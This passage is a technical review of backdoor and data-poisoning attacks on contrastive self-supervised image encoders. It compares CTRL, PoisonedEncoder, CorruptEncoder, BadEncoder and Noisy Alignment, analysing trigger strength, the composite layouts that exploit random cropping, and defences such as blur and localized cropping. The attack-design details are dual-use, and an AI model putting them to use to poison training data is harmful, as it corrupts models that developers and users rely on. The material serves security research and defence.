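The proof may be shaky, but Li and colleagues define an entanglement ratio that measures the overlap it describes. They took 800 clean CIFAR-10 pictures from each class, made ten views of each, and ran all 80,000 views through the encoder. They then put the trigger on 1,000 other pictures, drawn from all the classes, and found the 100 views nearest to each. The ratio is the share of these neighbours that belong to the target class.

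In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li and colleagues reverse the measurement by counting how many neighbours of clean target-class pictures are poisoned. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31 per cent of the neighbours were poisoned, and roughly the same share were clean pictures of the target class. After supervised training on poisoned data, poisoned pictures were no more common among the neighbours than pictures from any other wrong class. The original ratio is the more direct test of a backdoor because it uses pictures of all kinds with the trigger added, whereas the poisoned training pictures already show the target class and might lie near it for that reason alone.

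A supervised attack can succeed even when triggered images and the target class don't overlap in representation space, because the network trains on labeled poisoned images and can give two distant regions the same label. A linear probe trained on clean images has no examples of the trigger to learn from, so it will classify a triggered cat as a dog only if the cat's representation falls on the dog side of the boundary.

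The overlap also seems to form in the layers where the encoder recognises objects. Li and colleagues truncated a backdoored SimCLR encoder at four depths and trained a classifier on each output.

| Where the encoder ends | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, block 1 | 64.5% | 15.2% |
| Layer 3, block 2 | 72.1% | 54.2% |
| Layer 4, block 1 | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Layer 4, block 2 | 83.1% | 86.4% |

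The backdoor's success grows along with the model's ability to tell classes apart. This suggests that the backdoor is not a simple detector for the trigger pattern, which one might expect to work early on, since early layers respond to simple patterns.

Other groups' results suggest that for the attack to work, triggered pictures must gather together and must do so among the target class. Dai and colleagues found that adding CTRL's trigger to pictures from non-target classes raised their average similarity to one another by 0.31 with SimCLR, 0.20 with SimSiam, 0.12 with BYOL and less than 0.01 with MoCo v2. Success rates followed the same order, at 98, 93, 66 and about 10 per cent. With BYOL, a patch raised similarity by 0.11, almost as much as CTRL's trigger did, but its success rate was only 39 per cent, apparently because the patched pictures gathered less often among the target class.

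Throughout SimCLR training on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues compared the centre of the triggered pictures with the centre of the target class in feature space. The similarity stayed low for both CTRL and the patch, and CTRL's final success rate was 32 per cent, against the 85 per cent that Li and colleagues had reported. Sun and colleagues' encoders were also about ten points more accurate on clean pictures, so their training clearly differed from Li and colleagues', though it isn't obvious which difference mattered. They then optimised a trigger to keep the two groups close, and its success rate reached 91 per cent. This is better evidence that overlap drives success than any correlation would be. The low similarity for CTRL shows that matching views of poisoned pictures does not guarantee overlap.

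### When the trigger is too strong

Li and colleagues varied the strength of CTRL's pattern to test whether entanglement rises and then falls, using the same strength in training and at test time. As the pattern grew stronger, the entanglement ratio rose to 100 per cent and then fell gradually to zero. The attack success rate did the same, but started to fall later. They attribute the delay to the classifier assigning a whole region to the target class, so triggered pictures can move some way from the clean ones before they leave that region. Under supervised training, the success rate rose to about 100 per cent and stayed there.

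In another experiment they fixed the trigger's strength at 50 in training and varied it only at test time. The attack's success rate with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 rose from 36 per cent at a strength of 50 to 99 per cent at 250. The mixture model predicts this, because once training has aligned the trigger with the class, a stronger trigger increases the similarity. The collapse therefore seems to come from using too strong a trigger in training, although a test-time strength of 250 may be too low to reveal a fall.

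The follow-up work found the same rise and collapse with SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo. It also found this pattern with patch triggers, whose strength is measured by their size. The table gives success rates for images 32 pixels wide.

| Width of patch | Share of picture covered | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.1% | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 pixels | 2% | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
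| 10 pixels | 10% | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 pixels | 22% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 pixels | 39% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The scores vary between runs. With a 5-pixel patch, SimCLR scored 57 per cent in one run and 33 in another, but that variation is too small to explain a drop from 64 per cent to under 1. The near-zero scores are also below chance. If large patches merely scattered the pictures, about a tenth would still land in the target class. More likely, the patched pictures gather in a region of their own, which the probe assigns to some other class.

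An attacker therefore has to choose a moderate trigger strength. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* similarly requires that a trigger survive augmentation without dominating the picture. Its stated reason is to keep poisoned pictures usable for training.

### How much of the dog is left

Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to the loss of the picture's own content. A poisoned picture can link the trigger to dogs only if its representation contains both. Its dog features place it among clean pictures of dogs, and its trigger features connect it with every other picture that has the trigger. If the trigger features displace the dog features, the poisoned pictures still resemble each other, but nothing connects them to the class. This explanation doesn't depend on the cross terms, so the problem with vector lengths doesn't affect it.

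To check this, they estimated the mutual information between the representations of clean pictures and those of the same pictures with the trigger. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Here it is near zero if the encoder captures only the trigger, because all triggered pictures then have nearly the same representation, and higher if the encoder still captures what each picture shows.

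The estimate relies on counting neighbours. Each of 2,000 pictures has a clean and a triggered representation, which together form a pair. For each pair, the method finds the distance to its fifth-nearest pair, where the distance between two pairs is the larger of their clean and triggered distances. It then uses this to set a search range for the clean representations alone and another for the triggered ones alone, and counts how many fall within each. If the two versions are closely related, pictures that are neighbours in one set are neighbours in the other, and both counts are small. The formula is

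$$I = \psi(N) + \psi(k) - \frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\psi(a_i)+\psi(b_i)\big]$$

where $N = 2{,}000$, $k = 5$, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two counts for picture $i$, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If both counts were 5 for every picture, the result would be about 5.9. If both were 86, it would be about zero.

As the trigger grew stronger, mutual information in the supervised network quickly fell to its minimum and stayed there, while the attack kept succeeding. In the contrastive encoders, mutual information fell gradually. The attack on these encoders worked best while some mutual information remained, and failed as more of it disappeared.

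This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a stronger trigger changes many things at once. Li and colleagues treat the estimate as the share of semantic features that the encoder retains, but mutual information also includes background, colour and anything else that distinguishes one image from another. The estimate uses only 2,000 points in a high-dimensional space, so the trend is probably more reliable than the values.

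### The cat matters too

The attack requires the training pictures to keep their dog features but a cat at test time to lose its cat features. In the mixture model at $\alpha = 0.3$, the triggered cat has a similarity of 0.92 with cats and 0.39 with dogs after rescaling, even if trigger and dog coincide perfectly. The two similarities are equal only at $\alpha = 0.5$. The theorem guarantees some similarity with dogs, but that is not enough to make a classifier output *dog*.

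Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, think this is why earlier attacks were weak. They divide the representation of a triggered picture into a part that points towards the target class and a perpendicular part that encodes everything else. An attack has to increase the first and shrink the second. For a single vector of length 1, increasing the first already shrinks the second, so the division alone adds little. In practice, the earlier attacks never put the trigger on a cat during training, so the encoder never learned to ignore the cat.

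Their attack supplies such examples by placing a triggered picture of something else beside a clean picture of the target class. In Dai and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-100, its success rate was nearly 100 per cent with SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam, while CTRL's stayed near chance. That supports the argument, but the attack also changes how cropping pairs the trigger with the class, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of suppressing the cat.

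### Does robustness open the door to backdoors?

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which self-supervised learning made models more robust to such changes. They suggest, while calling it speculation, that training for invariance explains both this robustness and the weakness to backdoors, because it makes variants of a picture share a representation, and so a label, but also merges the trigger with the class. If so, robustness to adversarial examples may conflict with robustness to backdoors.

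Later results undermine the premise that these encoders are more robust. In *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) found the opposite. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, a supervised ImageNet network kept 16.2 per cent accuracy, SimCLR kept 4.4 per cent, and BYOL, which doesn't use negative pairs, kept 17.3 per cent. They attribute SimCLR's weakness to negative pairs that happen to show the same class. Pushing these apart spreads each class out and leaves more pictures near a boundary between classes.

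Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, dispute this. Averaged over many attacks on ImageNet, their supervised network lost 55 per cent of its accuracy, SimCLR 53, BYOL 48 and MoCo v3 46. They describe the self-supervised advantage as consistent, but of their seven self-supervised models, SwAV lost 57 per cent and DINO did no better than the supervised network. Two versions of MoCo differed more, although both match views: the original lost 71 per cent and MoCo v2 lost 52. They credit most of that improvement to the projection head.

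Invariance to cropping and recolouring does not necessarily extend to adversarial changes. In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) found that networks with standard training, including contrastive ones, represent a clean picture and its adversarial version quite differently. Adversarial training, which includes such altered pictures in the training data, reduced the difference.

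If the two kinds of robustness conflicted, adversarial training should make backdoors easier to plant, but the available tests, which use supervised networks, don't show this. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a backdoor that always worked after ordinary training succeeded at most 5 per cent of the time after adversarial training. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports less protection against triggers that nobody planted. Such patches still succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time on networks with mild adversarial training. Li and colleagues' test on contrastive learning also suggests that there is no conflict. Adding noise to the training pictures, which tends to make models more robust, had little effect on CTRL at low levels and cut its success to 16 per cent at a higher level, though the noise may simply have hidden the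 faint trigger.

The link between invariance and backdoors has better support, but it depends on the trigger. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) tested three inconspicuous triggers, including an image filter, that work well on supervised classifiers. They worked less well on contrastive encoders, even though the attacker in this test controlled the training. The paper attributes this to the triggers' resemblance to the augmentations. An encoder that learns to ignore colour changes will also ignore a trigger that only changes colour.

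## Random cropping as the step that ties trigger to target

Two random crops of one photograph can show different things. One crop of a street scene may contain a dog and the other only a lamp post, yet the loss still rewards the encoder for giving them similar vectors. An attacker can exploit this with a composite image that has an object of the target class in one region and the trigger in another. When one crop contains the object and the other contains the trigger, training pulls their representations together directly. In the patch attack, by contrast, the trigger sits on the target object and works by appearing in both crops.

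### Two crops of a strip

How often do two crops separate the regions? Suppose the training image is a strip of length 2, with a dog filling the left half and something else filling the right. A crop of length $s$ can start anywhere between 0 and $2-s$, and it stays inside the left half if it starts before $1-s$. The chance of this is $(1-s)/(2-s)$, and the chance of staying inside the right half is the same. Two independent crops therefore fall wholly in opposite halves with probability

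$$2\left(\frac{1-s}{2-s}\right)^2$$

For crops of length 0.5, this is 2/9, or 22 per cent. Crops longer than 1 can never do it, because they don't fit into either half.

A crop must also contain the trigger for the encoder to learn anything about it. Suppose the trigger is 0.2 long and sits in the middle of the right half, and that the right-hand crop must contain all of it.

| Length of each crop | Crops fall in opposite halves | Crops fall in opposite halves and one contains the trigger |
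|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 34% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 13% |
| 0.6 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 6% | 6% |
| over 1 | 0% | 0% |

Small crops usually miss the trigger and large ones straddle the boundary, so medium-sized crops work best for the attacker. The attacker doesn't choose the crop size, but can arrange the picture to suit the sizes developers normally use.

### One chosen picture

*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) introduced the earliest of these attacks. It uses no trigger and targets one chosen picture, such as a photograph of a stop sign that the attacker wants a classifier to label as a speed limit sign. In principle, the attacker has to find poisoned images that make the trained encoder's features for the stop sign as similar as possible to those for speed limit signs. This requires predicting how each poisoned image would change the encoder, without knowing the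 rest of the training data or the loss. The composite avoids this problem because the developer's own training makes the features of its two pictures similar.

They trained SimCLR encoders on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small training images, with 1 per cent of poison added. Each test had ten trials, each with a randomly chosen picture and a wrong class for it. With the CIFAR-10 encoder, the attack succeeded on eight of ten pictures from STL-10, nine of ten from a dataset of faces with and without masks, and five of ten satellite images. With the Tiny-ImageNet encoder, it succeeded on seven, ten and four respectively. When MoCo replaced SimCLR, the STL-10 results were six with the CIFAR-10 encoder and eight with the Tiny-ImageNet encoder, but there were too few trials to show a clear difference between the two methods.

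Liu and colleagues compared this with an older attack that blends the chosen picture and the target-class picture instead of placing them in separate regions. In every test, the composite succeeded on two or three more pictures out of ten than blending did. With the CIFAR-10 encoder, the average similarity between the chosen STL-10 picture and the target-class pictures was 0.18 without an attack, 0.46 with blending and 0.69 with composites. Blending is probably weaker because both crops of a blended picture contain the same mixture, so the encoder can match them without learning that the two original pictures are alike.

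The composite attack can still fail after it has made the two pictures similar. For most target classes it succeeded on all nine STL-10 pictures, but for *dog* it succeeded on only one. The classifier recognised only half of the ordinary dog pictures, so a picture made similar to one of them often didn't get the label *dog*.

### An object and a trigger

Liu and colleagues also tested a trigger by adding a patch to pictures of other classes and joining each to a picture of an aeroplane. The downstream classifier then labelled 96.5 per cent of patched STL-10 test images as aeroplanes. The attack worked less well on more complex pictures. In *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) attribute this partly to the backgrounds. An attacker with only a few pictures of the target class must reuse them, so the encoder may link the trigger to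 a repeated background, such as a lawn, rather than to the dog standing on it.

Their attack, CorruptEncoder, cuts the object out of its picture and places it on unrelated scenery, along with the trigger. It needs only three pictures of the target class. They derive the layout from the chance that two crops separate object and trigger. For crops of size $s$, let $p_1(s)$ be the chance that a crop falls inside the object, and $p_2(s)$ the chance that a crop contains the whole trigger and no part of the object. The attacker wants the layout that maximises the average over crop sizes up to the largest possible size $S$:

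$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

The best layout puts the object to one side and centres the trigger in the remaining space, where a crop has the most room around it. A larger background leaves more room for crops that contain the trigger without the object, but it makes any single crop less likely to land on the object. Zhang and colleagues found numerically that the best background is about twice as long as the object.

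The strip calculation gives the same result. With the dog's length fixed at 1 and the results averaged over all crop lengths from 0 to 1, the chance of separating the dog from the trigger is 2.2 per cent on a strip of length 1.5, 6.1 per cent on one of length 2 and 3.0 per cent on one of length 3. In the experiments, the attack success rate also peaked at a factor of two. This match is good evidence that the attack works through separated crops, because the calculation used no information about the encoder.

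Zhang and colleagues then compared four attacks by training MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100 with 650 poisoned images (0.5 per cent of the dataset) and fitting probes for four tasks. The table gives the success rates.

| Classes the probe learned | Patch on target class | CTRL | PoisonedEncoder | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 ImageNet classes | 5.5% | 28.8% | 76.7% | 96.2% |
| 100 other ImageNet classes | 14.3% | 20.5% | 53.2% | 89.9% |
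| Breeds of cat and dog | 4.6% | 35.4% | 45.8% | 72.1% |
| Kinds of flower | 1.0% | 18.0% | 44.4% | 89.0% |

The two attacks that use composites did better than the two that put the trigger on target-class pictures, even though the latter had hundreds of those pictures. PoisonedEncoder's success rate varied widely between dog breeds, with 61 per cent for komondors and 7 per cent for Rottweilers. CorruptEncoder reached at least 84 per cent for each of the four classes in that comparison. It also worked with MSF, which uses no negative pairs, reaching at least 91 per cent on three other training sets.

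CorruptEncoder ties the trigger to three objects, and the attack succeeds only if the classifier also recognises those objects. The CorruptEncoder+ variant therefore uses part of the poison for composites that join the reference pictures to other pictures of the same class. With five extra pictures, this raised the attack's success rate on cat and dog breeds from 72 to 94 per cent.

These results did not hold on CIFAR-10, where Dai and colleagues found that both PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder performed at chance. They attributed this to the many clean target-class images in the training data, although CorruptEncoder's 96.2 per cent result was for a class that also appeared in the training data.

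### Comparison with an attacker who controls training

How much does an attacker lose by controlling only the data? Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, study someone who takes a clean encoder, trains it further and passes on the result. If $f$ is the clean encoder and $f'$ the altered one, the attacker minimises

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\,[f'(x_*)\cdot f'(d)] \;-\; \lambda_1\, f'(d)\cdot f(d) \;-\; \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}\,[f'(x)\cdot f(x)]$$

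where $d$ is a reference picture of a dog, $x$ is any other picture, $x_*$ is the same picture with the trigger, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The first term moves all triggered pictures to the dog. The second keeps the dog where the clean encoder put it, and the third does the same for ordinary pictures.

The attack succeeded 95.0 to 99.7 per cent of the time across six combinations of training set and later task. Jia and colleagues removed each of its three terms in turn, starting from a version that succeeded 99.7 per cent of the time. Success dropped to chance without the first term and to 59 per cent without the second. Removing the third damaged the encoder so much that accuracy on ordinary images fell from 76 to 50 per cent. Success fell to 9 per cent because the classifier no longer recognised the reference picture.

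Even this attacker depends on a good reference picture. Three pictures of trucks gave success rates of 99.7, 11.6 and 0.2 per cent when used one at a time, and 99.2 per cent when used together.

In designing Noisy Alignment, Chen and colleagues wanted to reproduce the effect of the first term by poisoning alone. Write $u$ for the reference dog's representation, with length 1, and $v$ for that of a triggered cat. Their split into an aligned and a perpendicular part, described earlier, is then

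$$v = a\,u + v_\perp, \qquad a = v\cdot u, \qquad \cos(v,u) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+\|v_\perp\|^2}}$$

If a triggered cat picture has a similarity of 0.39 to dogs, the part of its embedding perpendicular to the dog direction has length 0.92. To raise the similarity to 0.9, training must shrink that part to 0.44. If training does this for cats, trucks and ships, the embeddings of triggered pictures become more alike and cluster around the dog embedding.

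Chen and colleagues first tested the idea with an attacker inside the training loop, who gives the loss a triggered image and a separate image of the target class as if they were two views of the same image. The backdoor was nearly as reliable as BadEncoder's or more reliable, and the representations of triggered images did lose their spread at right angles to the reference. This shows that suppression accompanies a strong attack, but not that it causes the attack's strength, since any attack that moves all triggered images to one place will have this effect.

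To get such pairs from data alone, Noisy Alignment joins the two pictures in one composite. The layout maximises the chance that one crop contains the trigger and stays inside the triggered picture while the other stays inside the target-class picture. The paper derives that the pictures should touch, because any gap enlarges the canvas and makes useful crops rarer.

Earlier attacks had used similar composites. The trigger version of PoisonedEncoder put the trigger on pictures of other classes and joined them to pictures of the target class, and CorruptEncoder puts its trigger on unrelated scenery. Both pushed the encoder to some extent towards ignoring what surrounded the trigger. Noisy Alignment adds an explicit explanation of why this helps, a different layout and more varied pictures. It also needs many more target-class pictures than CorruptEncoder, and its success on CIFAR-10 levelled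 off at about 1,000.

The table gives success rates from Chen and colleagues' experiments. "Paired in training" is their attacker inside the training loop.

| Dataset | Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | Patch on target class | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | CorruptEncoder+ | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |
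| ImageNet-100 | Paired in training | 97.3% | 98.5% | 96.1% | 97.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | BadEncoder | 97.1% | 98.4% | 94.2% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch on target class | 67.6% | 40.1% | 69.1% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noisy Alignment | 75.9% | 72.6% | 79.9% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Paired in training | 69.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | BadEncoder | 72.2% | 81.8% | 65.1% | 77.9% |

On ImageNet-100, the data-only attacker loses nothing with SimSiam, about 12 points with MoCo v2 and around 30 with BYOL and SimCLR. On CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment beat BadEncoder with three of the four methods, even though it is the weaker attacker and BadEncoder is supposed to be an upper bound. The version of BadEncoder in this comparison was probably not at full strength, since Jia and colleagues had reached 98.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 images, although with an encoder trained on STL-10. Chen and colleagues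 used about 2,500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, which is 5 per cent of the training set, not 0.5 per cent as they report.

The two papers report very different success rates for the older attacks. With MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100 and about 650 poisoned images, the patch attack succeeded 51 per cent of the time in Chen and colleagues' tests and 5.5 per cent in Zhang and colleagues'. CorruptEncoder reached 96 per cent in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but even its improved form reached only 55 per cent in Chen and colleagues'. The choice of target class and the length of training may each explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues trained for 300 passes through the data, against Zhang and colleagues' 200, and found that CorruptEncoder often reached 60 to 80 per cent within the first 100 passes and then declined. Rankings within one paper are therefore more reliable than comparisons between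 papers.

### Keeping the crops together

If these attacks depend on crops that show different things, they should fail when the crops are forced to overlap. Chen and colleagues tested this by requiring each crop to cover at least 0.8 of the picture, so that no crop fits inside one half and any two share at least 0.6 of the picture. The success rate of Noisy Alignment fell from 82.3 to 0.5 per cent, which is no better than chance with 100 classes. With no random cropping at all, it was 0.9 per cent. Removing random cropping also reduced PoisonedEncoder's success from eight pictures in ten to one in ten.

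However, large crops also harmed the encoder. Clean accuracy fell from 66.1 to 42.9 per cent in the first of these tests, and a backdoor might fail in a poor encoder simply because the encoder doesn't group the target class well.

Zhang and colleagues ran a test that largely avoids this problem. In their "localized cropping", the first crop is random, and the second must come from a slightly enlarged region around it. Both crops can still be small, but they can't be far apart. The table shows the results for CorruptEncoder with MoCo v2.

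| How training made the two views | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Usual crops and other alterations | 61.2% | 89.9% |
| Usual crops, no other alterations | 44.7% | 69.3% |
| No random cropping | 31.1% | 2.0% |
| Second crop within a region enlarged by 20% | 56.3% | 0.9% |
| Second crop within a region enlarged by 30% | 58.5% | 17.1% |
| Second crop within a region enlarged by 50% | 61.0% | 84.1% |

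Keeping the crops close together stopped the attack but lowered accuracy by 5 points. The backdoor returned steadily as the crops were allowed to move further apart. The distance between the crops matters apart from its effect on accuracy, because low accuracy alone doesn't stop the attack. The encoder in the second row had 44.7 per cent accuracy, lower than any encoder trained with localized crops, and still had a strong backdoor.

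Localized cropping should do little against a patch pasted onto images of the target class, because that attack works when both views contain the patch, and taking the two crops close together makes this more likely. This is a prediction, since Zhang and colleagues tested localized cropping only against CorruptEncoder and CorruptEncoder+.

### Why a trigger in one view can work after all

Composite attacks succeed through pairs that have the trigger in only one view. This seems to contradict an experiment by Saha and colleagues, in which the backdoor almost vanished when they put the patch into only one of the two views.

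The difference may lie in what else the two views share. In Saha and colleagues' experiment, one view came from the patched photograph and the other from a clean copy. Both usually showed the same dog in the same place, so the encoder could match them by the dog and ignore the patch. When the crops of a composite separate the trigger from the dog completely, they share no part of the picture, so the encoder can match them only by giving the trigger and the dog similar representations.

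The loss gradient is also much larger for the second kind of pair. In the earlier InfoNCE example, two views with a similarity of 0.9 had a loss of 0.02. With the same temperature and negatives, a dog and a trigger with a similarity of 0 have a loss of 1.10, and a small increase in their similarity lowers the loss about thirty times as much as the same increase would for the two views.

This explanation is an interpretation of the two sets of results, and neither paper tests it directly. Chen and colleagues make a related argument that the crops should be kept apart, because anything else the two views share can become a shortcut that lets the encoder match them without learning the link the attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues similarly attribute the weakness of the patch attack to both views coming from the same target-class picture.

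The closest thing to a test is an attack that Chen and colleagues ran inside the training loop. It paired a triggered picture with a separate picture of the target class, so only one view contained the trigger and the views had no source image in common. It succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time with MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, the same method and dataset as in Saha and colleagues' experiment. A trigger in one view can therefore produce a strong backdoor. But the triggered pictures came from a general collection rather than from the target class alone, so the two experiments differed in more than shared content. A cleaner test would keep the patched dog photographs, leave the patch in one view and vary only how much of the photograph the two views share.

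## Which triggers survive augmentation

An encoder can learn only from the parts of a trigger that survive augmentation. Random cropping, which composite attacks exploit, can also cut the trigger out of a view, and the other standard augmentations can change its colours, convert it to greyscale or blur it. If the trigger remains in only one of two views of the same object, training the encoder to match those views teaches it to ignore the trigger.

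| Alteration | Small patch | Fine, faint pattern over the whole picture | Colour filter over the whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crop, enlarged | Often cuts it off | Shifts and stretches it | Leaves it |
| Colour change | Leaves its shape | Leaves its shape | Looks much like it |
| Greyscale | Leaves its light and dark parts | Removes it if it is only in the colours | Removes most of it |
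| Blur | Softens it | Removes most of it | Leaves it |

How much these effects matter depends on how often training applies each augmentation. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, each crop covers at least 20% of the image, and training blurs 50% of views and converts 20% to greyscale (10% with BYOL).

### Where the patch sits

A CIFAR-10 picture, 32 pixels wide, might contain a patch 5 pixels wide. If each crop is 22 pixels wide, it covers just under half the picture's area and has 11 possible positions across and 11 down.

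- If the patch is in the centre, every crop contains all of it.
- If the patch is in a random place, both crops contain all of it 26 per cent of the time.
- If the patch is right in a corner, only one crop position in 121 contains all of it. Both crops do so about once in 15,000 pairs, and both contain at least some of it 4 per cent of the time.

A corner patch should therefore make a poor trigger, and Li and colleagues found that it does. They poisoned 1 per cent of the training set and compared patches in random places, patches fixed in the lower right corner, and their own CTRL pattern. The table gives the success rates.

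| Dataset | Trigger | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch in a random place | 33.2% | 46.2% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch in the corner | 10.5% | 11.2% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CTRL | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Patch in a random place | 4.2% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CTRL | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | Patch in a random place | 10.2% | 7.6% | 5.5% |
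| ImageNet-100 | CTRL | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the corner patch did no better than chance with any of the three methods, even though the test images showed it in full. This agrees with Saha and colleagues' one-view experiment. However, the corner patch is both easier to crop out and always in the same place, and either difference could explain the result. Testing a patch fixed in the centre would separate the two explanations.

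### A pattern without a location

CTRL avoids the cropping problem by spreading its trigger across the whole image. It separates the image's brightness from its colour, strengthens a few spatial frequencies in the colour, and recombines the two. People notice fine changes in colour much less than changes in brightness, so the result looks almost unaltered.

The ripple pattern survives cropping because it covers the whole picture, so every crop is also covered in ripples. Cropping changes where the pattern starts, and enlarging the crop stretches it. Enlarging a crop with a fifth of the picture's area to full size makes it about 2.2 times as wide, so the ripples can appear at up to 2.2 times their original spacing. Colour changes also leave the ripples in place because they apply the same rule to every pixel.

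Converting an image to greyscale removes CTRL's pattern completely, because CTRL alters only the colours. If training turns a fifth of views grey, both views keep their colour in 64 per cent of pairs, and only one does in 32 per cent. Pairs that help the attack therefore outnumber pairs that work against it by two to one.

With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, this gave a success rate of 85.3 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, 1 per cent of the training set is every picture of the target class, but CTRL also worked with fewer poisoned pictures. With SimCLR, it succeeded 59 per cent of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent, and 12 per cent of the time at 0.1 per cent, or 50 pictures.

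The backdoor also affected classifiers for other datasets. When Li and colleagues trained an encoder on poisoned CIFAR-100 and a CIFAR-10 classifier on top of it, the trigger cut the classifier's accuracy from 55.7 to 20.5 per cent. CTRL's success rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 85 per cent with ResNet-18, their default, to 38 per cent with the smaller ShuffleNet-V2, although they describe the attack as insensitive to the type of network.

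Results were weaker on ImageNet-100, with 20.4 per cent for SimCLR, even though Li and colleagues had shrunk the images to 64×64 pixels. Dai and colleagues used 224×224 images and found almost no effect. They suggest that the pattern spreads too thinly over that many pixels. This explanation is not quite convincing, because the pattern covers the whole image at any size.

The reported measurements suggest that the trigger was too faint on ImageNet-100. By LPIPS, a score for how different two pictures look, it changed CIFAR-10 pictures about 1,600 times as much as ImageNet-100 pictures. Adding it to pictures of different classes raised the average similarity of their representations by at most 0.0002 in the ImageNet-100 encoders, compared with 0.31 for SimCLR on CIFAR-10.

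Dai and colleagues also kept their patch the same size on both datasets, so it covered a far smaller share of each ImageNet-100 image. This may explain why the patch attack failed in their ImageNet-100 tests but worked for Saha and colleagues, whose patch was 50 pixels wide.

### What blur does to a fine pattern

SimCLR and MoCo v2 include blur as a standard augmentation, but Li and colleagues left it out. Chen and colleagues tested CTRL on CIFAR-10 with and without blur.

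| Method | Success rate without blur | Success rate with blur | Clean accuracy without blur | Clean accuracy with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 40.1% | 11.2% | 79.0% | 82.3% |
| BYOL | 67.9% | 13.4% | 82.3% | 84.1% |
| SimSiam | 68.5% | 13.4% | 70.4% | 72.9% |
| SimCLR | 81.1% | 22.0% | 69.1% | 72.4% |

Blur reduced three of the four attack success rates to near chance, and clean accuracy was 2 to 3 percentage points higher with it. On ImageNet-100, where all training included blur, CTRL succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time with every method.

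Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. In a fine pattern, those surroundings contain both the peaks and the troughs of the ripple, which cancel out. For Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ and ripples that repeat every $P$ pixels, the share of the ripple's strength that remains is

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2}$$

| Spacing of the ripples | Remaining after blur of width 1 pixel | Remaining after blur of width 2 pixels |
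|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0.7% | less than 0.001% |
| 4 pixels | 29% | 0.7% |
| 8 pixels | 73% | 29% |
| 16 pixels | 93% | 73% |

CTRL uses high frequencies, that is, closely spaced ripples, because they are hard to see. The same choice makes them easy to blur away.

Blurring only half the views does so much damage because a pair helps the attack when both views keep the pattern and works against it when only one does. Suppose that any blur removes the pattern, and that greyscale removes it from a fifth of views as before. A view then keeps the pattern 40 per cent of the time. Both views keep it in 16 per cent of pairs, and only one does in 48 per cent, so pairs that work against the attack now outnumber those that help it by three to one. This overstates the effect somewhat, because the weakest blur that Chen and colleagues apply changes very little.

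With blur, the trigger still lowered accuracy but no longer caused pictures to be classified as the target class. MoCo v2 reached 82.3 per cent accuracy on ordinary pictures and 63.7 per cent on pictures with the trigger, which it assigned to the target class no more often than chance.

Blur also doesn't explain why MoCo v2 resists CTRL more than the other methods, since CTRL had its lowest success rate against MoCo v2 even without blur. Dai and colleagues, who found the same resistance, suggest that MoCo v2's momentum encoder, a slowly updated copy of its network, makes it less sensitive to fixed patterns. But BYOL also uses a momentum encoder, and CTRL succeeded against it about two-thirds of the time in both groups' tests.

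### Triggers that look like augmentation

*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* compares several inconspicuous triggers designed for supervised classifiers, including colour filters and WaNet, which warps the image slightly. The attacker in this paper can retrain the encoder, as in BadEncoder, so a trigger that fails in this setting would probably also fail for an attacker who can only poison the data.

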